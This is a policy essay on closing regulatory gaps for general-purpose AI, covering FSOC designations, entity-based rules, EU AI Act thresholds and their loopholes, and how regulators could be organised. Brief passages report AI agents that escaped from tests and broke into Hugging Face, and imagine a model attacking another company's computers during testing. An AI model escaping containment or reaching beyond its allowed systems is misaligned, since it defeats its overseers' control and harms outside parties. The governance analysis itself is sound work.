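Communications may be the first sector where the regulatory perimeter changes, because the British government plans regulations for 2027 that would extend illegal content duties to more chatbots. Researchers could compare chatbot functions that the Online Safety Act already covers, such as live web search, with those that the regulations would add. They could not lawfully test the chatbots by requesting illegal images, so they would have to rely more on Ofcom's records and on changes to the chatbots' features.

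The boundary of US health regulation could provide another case if the FDA turns its August 2026 discussion paper into policy. The paper asked 26 questions, and comments were due by October 19, according to Innolitics. Researchers could compare any definitions developers requested in their comments, before any rule changed, with the products those developers later launched.

Only a few companies develop the leading chatbots, so even a clear pattern in the answers could not show why any one of them changed its product. A regulator or court could require internal documents. Almazora reports that the FTC used such a power in October 2026 to demand material from Anthropic on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. An email comparing two designs by the licences each required would be better evidence of motive than anything developers have published.

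## What closes the gaps and what each remedy costs

A government can close a gap without proving arbitrage, because a bad pension recommendation costs the customer just as much if the developer never thought about financial law. Motive matters more when the government chooses a remedy, because every remedy sets a new boundary for which rules apply, and a developer that wants lighter rules will look for a way around it.

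### Designating firms one at a time

Legislators can extend a regulatory perimeter by defining a new regulated activity or by letting a regulator name particular companies. The United States tried the second method with non-banks after 2008.

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the heads of the federal financial regulators and is chaired by the Treasury secretary. The council can place a non-bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. This takes a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary. The company must then meet capital, liquidity and risk management requirements and plan for its own failure.

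FSOC designated four companies in 2013 and 2014 and had none left by October 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?*

| Company | What happened to its size | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | Assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $498 billion in 2016, mostly before designation | FSOC removed it |
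| GE Capital | Sold $272 billion of assets from 2012 to 2016 | FSOC removed it |
| MetLife | Moved about $220 billion of assets to a new company in 2017 | A court cancelled it |
| Prudential | Grew | FSOC removed it |

MetLife's case shows that a single designation can take a lot of work and still be overturned in court. *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016) recounts that FSOC notified the insurer in July 2013, met its representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. The council voted 9–1 for designation in December 2014, and Judge Collyer cancelled the decision fifteen months later.

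She gave two reasons. First, FSOC had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress and had defined what counted as a threat to stability, but it departed from both standards without admitting it. Second, it refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The Federal Reserve had not yet written the special rules for designated insurers, so neither the costs nor the benefits were easy to estimate. The government later dropped its appeal, and no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

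The companies' shrinkage is harder to judge. MetLife's chief executive, Steve Kandarian, said the company planned to shed much of its American retail business because of the "significant competitive disadvantage" of designation, according to Insurance Journal's *MetLife Wins Court Appeal to Strike Down Systemic Risk Tag* (2016). A rule has worked if a company becomes smaller and safer to escape it, but not if the company only passes the same risks to another under lighter supervision. The asset figures don't show which of these happened.

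Designation also depends on who is in office. FSOC adopted guidance in 2019 that made designation a last resort, reversed it in 2023, and proposed in March 2026 to restore most of it. The proposal in the Federal Register (2026) would require the council to estimate how likely a company was to get into distress, and to designate it only if the expected benefits justified the costs. The council was still working on the final version in July, according to the US Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes that the council has not designated any company in over a decade. *The Last SIFI* calls Prudential's release from designation "unwise and illegal".

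FSOC could not use this power on a typical AI developer, because a company is eligible only if at least 85 percent of its revenue or assets come from, or relate to, financial activities. Britain's regime for critical third parties has no such test, so the Treasury could designate a developer that many banks depend on. That would protect the banks, but not a hospital that uses the same model or a person who asks a chatbot about their pension.

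A developer with good lawyers might well delay a designation for years, as MetLife did, and a new government might then abandon it. But Collyer left the power to designate intact. She held that MetLife was eligible, and the council lost because of two avoidable errors. A regulator that publishes its criteria, follows them and weighs the costs has a better chance in court. It would still struggle to quantify the likelihood that a general-purpose model will fail, which is the kind of estimate the 2026 proposal requires.

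### Same activity, same rules

FSOC's alternative to designating companies is to focus first on the risks of specific activities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the March proposal as a return to that approach, according to the US Treasury. A rule that covers an activity treats competitors equally and gives a company no reason to shrink or change its legal form. Regulators also don't have to guess which company is dangerous.

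However, FSOC can only recommend that another agency regulate an activity. Marcus Stanley of the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform therefore called the approach "an excuse for doing nothing" (ThinkAdvisor, *Once Feared on Wall Street, FSOC Is Now in Retreat*, 2018). The 2026 proposal goes a little further and would let the council ask an agency to explain in writing, by a deadline, what it planned to do, but this will not help if no agency has power over the company.

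An activity rule fits chatbots best where the answer closely resembles a regulated service. Any recommendation of a named pension plan to an individual would have to meet a suitability standard, whether it came from an adviser, a bank's app or a general assistant. The same approach could cover advice on whether chest pain needs an ambulance. A developer could no longer avoid the rule by calling its product general-purpose.

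The rules for chatbots and human advisers should not always be identical, though. An adviser who misunderstands pension guarantees may harm a few dozen clients. If a chatbot gave the same faulty recommendation to one in 1,000 of the roughly 9 million British adults who ask general-purpose AI about money, it would affect 9,000 people. Checking only whether each recommendation suits the customer could miss the shared fault. But holding developers to an adviser's full duties might lead them to make chatbots refuse simple questions about how pensions work.

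Borio and colleagues distinguish between regulating activities and regulating organisations. An activity rule can address the harm from one bad recommendation, because that harm comes from the activity. An untested update affects every activity at once, and the harm comes from the developer's procedures, which is a reason to regulate the developer as an organisation.

### Entity-based rules for the largest developers

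*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) is the fullest proposal of this kind. It would apply special rules to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and the paper leaves open how strict the rules should be. The lightest rules would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous abilities it found, while the strictest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear power plants.

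They justify the choice by comparing medicines with banks. A pill does not become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so a regulator can approve the product. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so supervisors watch the whole bank. AI products are closer to financial products, because a developer can update a model, connect it to new tools or weaken its security at any time.

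Rules triggered by a model's properties can miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that improved its answers by using more computation after a user asked a question. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding but almost certainly used less training computation than the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. If a dangerous ability triggered the rule instead, a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for that ability.

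An entity-based rule also covers dangers that do not come from a released model. A developer might fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, let thieves copy a valuable training method, or combine two models that are safe alone but dangerous together. A company-wide duty could have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing, because it would not depend on whether the model was on sale.

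A company that spends $1.6 billion could try to get below the threshold by splitting into two subsidiaries that spend $800 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that a split would be obvious because only five to ten American firms would be candidates. Their reply is convincing. Conduits survived for years partly because regulators had chosen to exempt them, not because their links to banks were hidden.

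The threshold would also miss companies that spend less but still develop dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread. They would keep the entity-based rules even then, because the leading companies would still create risks that nobody had seen before.

The proposal concerns new and severe risks from the most advanced systems, so it would not necessarily close the gaps that affect ordinary users. A wrong pension recommendation, for example, is neither new nor severe. A legislature could add a duty to investigate and correct widespread errors, but the regulator would need to know which errors matter in medicine, finance and news.

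The US government could also give part of the job to the developers through a self-regulatory organisation, which *Lawfare* describes as an industry body whose rules legally bind its members. Every leading developer would have to follow its rules, and could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could recruit engineers more easily than most agencies, but its members would have an interest in weak rules. *Lawfare* argues that the design of its governance and the supervising agency can limit this danger. The history of the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it supervised, suggests that the body's source of funding would matter as much as its formal powers.

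### The EU's duties on model developers

The EU has tried a broader approach in its AI Act, which sets cross-sector rules for developers of general-purpose models. These rules apply even if no bank or hospital uses the models.

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act regulated finished AI systems according to their purpose. After ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, companies began to argue about who was responsible for what. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains that companies building systems said they could not answer for faults in someone else's model, while model developers said that risks arose only when someone used the model. Legislators then added separate duties for the models. Meyers and colleagues wrote the paper for a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, which helped support the work, but the legal history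 it describes is on the public record.

The amount of computation used in training determines much of how a developer is regulated. South Korea, whose AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026, uses a similar test.

| Rule | Training computation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | More than 10²³ operations, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Normally counts as general-purpose |
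| EU: systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| EU: modified model | More than a third of the original model's total | The company that modified it normally becomes its provider |
| South Korea: high-performance AI | At least 10²⁶ operations, with further conditions | Duties to manage risk |

In the EU, developers of general-purpose AI models must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents.

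These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

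The first known uses of these powers concern AI agents that escaped from tests. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. In December, Reuters reported that formal investigations were planned, which suggests that the answers did not settle the matter. Neither step is a finding that a company broke the law, and it is too early to know whether enforcement will change how developers work.

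The EU regime gives a public authority a general power to inspect a model and order its developer to act, which no sectoral regulator in Britain, the United States or Singapore has. It therefore comes closest to closing the gap in oversight during testing. It helps less with the missing "not", because systemic risk refers to serious, large-scale harm from the most capable models, and a wrongly rejected bank complaint would probably not qualify.

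Meyers and colleagues also identify a gap in incident reporting. If a model does not pose systemic risk, its developer has no duty to monitor it after release, and the Act does not require the developer and the companies that use the model to tell each other about serious incidents.

Korea's law is weaker. A company whose system meets the threshold must manage risks throughout the system's life and set up a way to respond to safety incidents, but when the law took effect, the government acknowledged that no existing model met all the conditions. The maximum fine for ignoring an order to comply is 30 million won (around $20,000), far less than a large developer would lose from bad publicity, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

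### New room for arbitrage in the AI Act

With a numerical threshold, developers know exactly where lighter treatment begins. A developer planning to train a model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could cut a tenth of the training and fall just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The Act makes crude avoidance harder by letting the Commission classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and by counting computation spent on fine-tuning and on generating synthetic training data.

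The rule for modified models leaves more room for arbitrage. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and another company trains it further with 1.5 × 10²⁵. A new model trained with that much extra computation would exceed the systemic-risk threshold. But the extra training is less than a third of the original total, so the company would not normally take on a provider's duties for the modified version. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could decide otherwise. The rule also misses important changes that require little training, because removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation.

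The larger problem is that training computation may become a poor guide to risk. Caputo (2025) argues that rules based on the scale of pre-training, the first and formerly largest stage of a model's training, become less effective as developers turn to other ways of improving their models. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, also weakens these rules. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) sets out seven principles for counting cost and computation consistently, partly to make gaming harder. Even if better counting stopped developers from hiding computation, they could still build a dangerous model with less of it.

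A computation threshold still has one advantage over the intended-use test in medical device law. A developer can avoid that test by quickly redescribing its chatbot, but using less computation to stay below a threshold may make the model worse. Governments can also combine tests. California applies its strictest duties only to companies that exceed both a computation threshold and a revenue threshold. This spares small companies, but it also lets a developer avoid those duties by staying below either threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the European and American regimes have converged on similar duties for developers but still differ in what they govern.

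Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act also generally excludes testing products before they go on the market. Without such a research exemption, a university might need a compliance department to run an experiment. But the exemption also lets a company argue that its most powerful unreleased model is still a research project, even if the model writes the company's code or attacks another company's computers during a test.

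The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an unintended break-in fits that definition poorly. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run, which supports a broader reading of the developer's duties. The outcome of the OpenAI and Anthropic cases could depend on which reading prevails. Lawmakers could remove most of the doubt by exempting small experiments but not tests in which a highly capable model can reach outside systems.

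The split between models and systems brings back the problem of intended use. The Act's strictest ordinary rules apply to high-risk systems, which it mostly identifies by what their makers intend them to do. The list includes systems for assessing creditworthiness and for deciding which emergency patients need care first, but not systems for giving investment advice. A general chatbot can answer a question about chest pain, and its developer can still say that it never intended the product for triage.

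A written restriction can even reduce a developer's duties. When another company turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must normally give that company information and technical access, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody may use the system this way. A developer may write such a restriction in good faith, but it could also do so while profiting from customers who ignore it.

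If the same company develops both the model and the chatbot, the Commission's AI Office can supervise both, so separating them on paper does little to avoid oversight. Authorities can also evaluate a general-purpose system that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose. The room for arbitrage is therefore greatest when different companies supply the model and the system, because each can claim the other is responsible.

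Developers can also comply differently in different places. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere but provide the full European documentation only to European customers. The opposing argument is that safety measures change the model itself, and maintaining a separate version for each market would cost too much. Both can be true, because documentation rules are easy to confine to Europe, while a change in how a model responds to dangerous requests is more likely to spread to other markets.

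The Act's defenders can reasonably reply that all laws have boundaries and that the Act's boundaries concern serious models and large companies. A developer that stays just below a systemic-risk threshold still has the Act's basic duties, whereas in Britain a developer outside the FCA's perimeter has no duties under financial regulation.

### When regulators overlap

Governments could also leave the rules mostly as they are and reorganise the regulators. Jacob Gersen's *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006) uses "overlap" for cases where more than one agency has power over the same matter, and "underlap" for regulatory gaps, where part of a field belongs to no agency. Gersen treats both as choices that a legislature can make deliberately.

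One country can have both in the same field, as earlier cases show.

| | One regulator | Several regulators |
|---|---|---|
| No gap in the matter concerned | Singapore's MAS supervises both banks and insurers | State and federal examiners both inspect an American state bank |
| A gap remains | Ofcom covers a chatbot's web search but not its private answers | Ofcom and the ICO both investigated Grok, but Ofcom could not act on illegal images from the standalone service |

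As the last case shows, adding regulators does not automatically close a gap, because two regulators can have power over the same part of a product while neither has power over the rest.

Overlap can still be valuable. Gersen argues that competition between agencies can encourage them to develop expertise and reveal what they know, which helps the legislature control them. A second regulator can also catch faults that the first one misses. If each regulator misses 30 percent of faulty models and they test independently, both miss only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). If the second simply accepts the first one's results, the figure stays at 30 percent. Washington Mutual's supervision was closer to the second case, because the FDIC relied heavily on the OTS. Overlap also makes capture harder, since a company that wins over one regulator still has to deal with the other.

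Overlapping oversight also has drawbacks. A hospital might have to explain the same software to two inspectors in different formats. Regulators may give contradictory orders, or each may wait for the other to act. If a company can choose between them, overlap leads to the kind of competition in leniency that troubled American banking. The benefit therefore depends on both regulators keeping their own powers, whichever one the company prefers.

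*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, 2012) looks for ways to keep the benefits of shared authority while reducing its drawbacks. Agencies can consult each other before they decide, sign agreements on who does what, or write rules together. A president can also push them to cooperate. In 2010, for example, the US environmental and transport agencies issued coordinated standards for cars. One had authority over greenhouse gases and the other over fuel economy, so without coordination carmakers might have faced conflicting requirements for the same engines.

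British regulators could do something similar for general-purpose models. The FCA, the Care Quality Commission and Ofcom could agree to ask for the model's name and version in every report of an AI error, and compare the reports each month. They might then find that the bank, the hospital and the broadcaster all had errors after the same update. Meyers and colleagues propose a broader exchange of this kind, with standard report forms and safeguards for trade secrets, security and competition. It would be cheap compared with a new regulator, though companies would need protection from rivals who might use the reports against them.

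But coordination cannot give regulators a power that none of them has. The American car standards worked because each agency already had authority over the carmakers, whereas none of these three British regulators could order a developer to fix its model. Freeman and Rossi's methods work much better where regulators' powers overlap than where they leave a gap.

### A single AI regulator

A single regulator could have power over developers from the start. It would collect reports from every sector and employ scarce technical experts in one place, and developers would deal with one authority instead of several. These are the main attractions of the regulator that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants for Britain.

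The main drawback of a new regulator is the loss of sector knowledge. A software engineer can show that a model dropped the word "not", but it takes a clinician to judge whether the resulting advice about ibuprofen could kill a patient, and someone who knows financial law to judge whether a rejected complaint deserved compensation. Hiring people from every field would recreate the old divisions within one agency, but without them the regulator would make worse decisions about the uses that do most of the harm.

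Merging regulators can close gaps in the law, but the merged regulator may still overlook risks that it has the power to supervise. Around 2000, Britain combined the supervision of banks, insurers and investment firms in the Financial Services Authority. The authority closed many gaps between financial licences, but it missed the danger at Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that suffered a bank run in September 2007. Its supervisors had paid too little attention to how the bank funded itself. In 2013 the government split the authority into the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, partly because protecting customers and keeping banks sound require different skills.

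An AI regulator would also need a legal definition of AI, and companies would have a reason to keep their products outside it. A lender might replace an AI model with older statistical software that discriminates just as much. Sectoral rules avoid this problem, because lending law applies to the decision however the lender makes it.

Most of these objections apply to a regulator that takes over every use of AI, and are weaker against one that supervises only developers and leaves the bank, the hospital and the broadcaster to their existing regulators. The EU already divides the work roughly this way, with the Commission responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities, many of them sectoral, for most systems. A regulator of developers could inspect the model behind the three errors and order a correction without deciding how a hospital should write its letters.

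This division would create a new boundary. The bank might blame the model, while the developer might blame the bank's instructions or its failure to check the summaries. Meyers and colleagues would require every company in the chain to share the information others need to resolve an incident, regardless of fault. The developer would have to disclose what changed in the update, and the bank how it had used the model. Some disputes would still take months, so the law would also have to specify who must stop using the faulty version while the regulators work out the cause.
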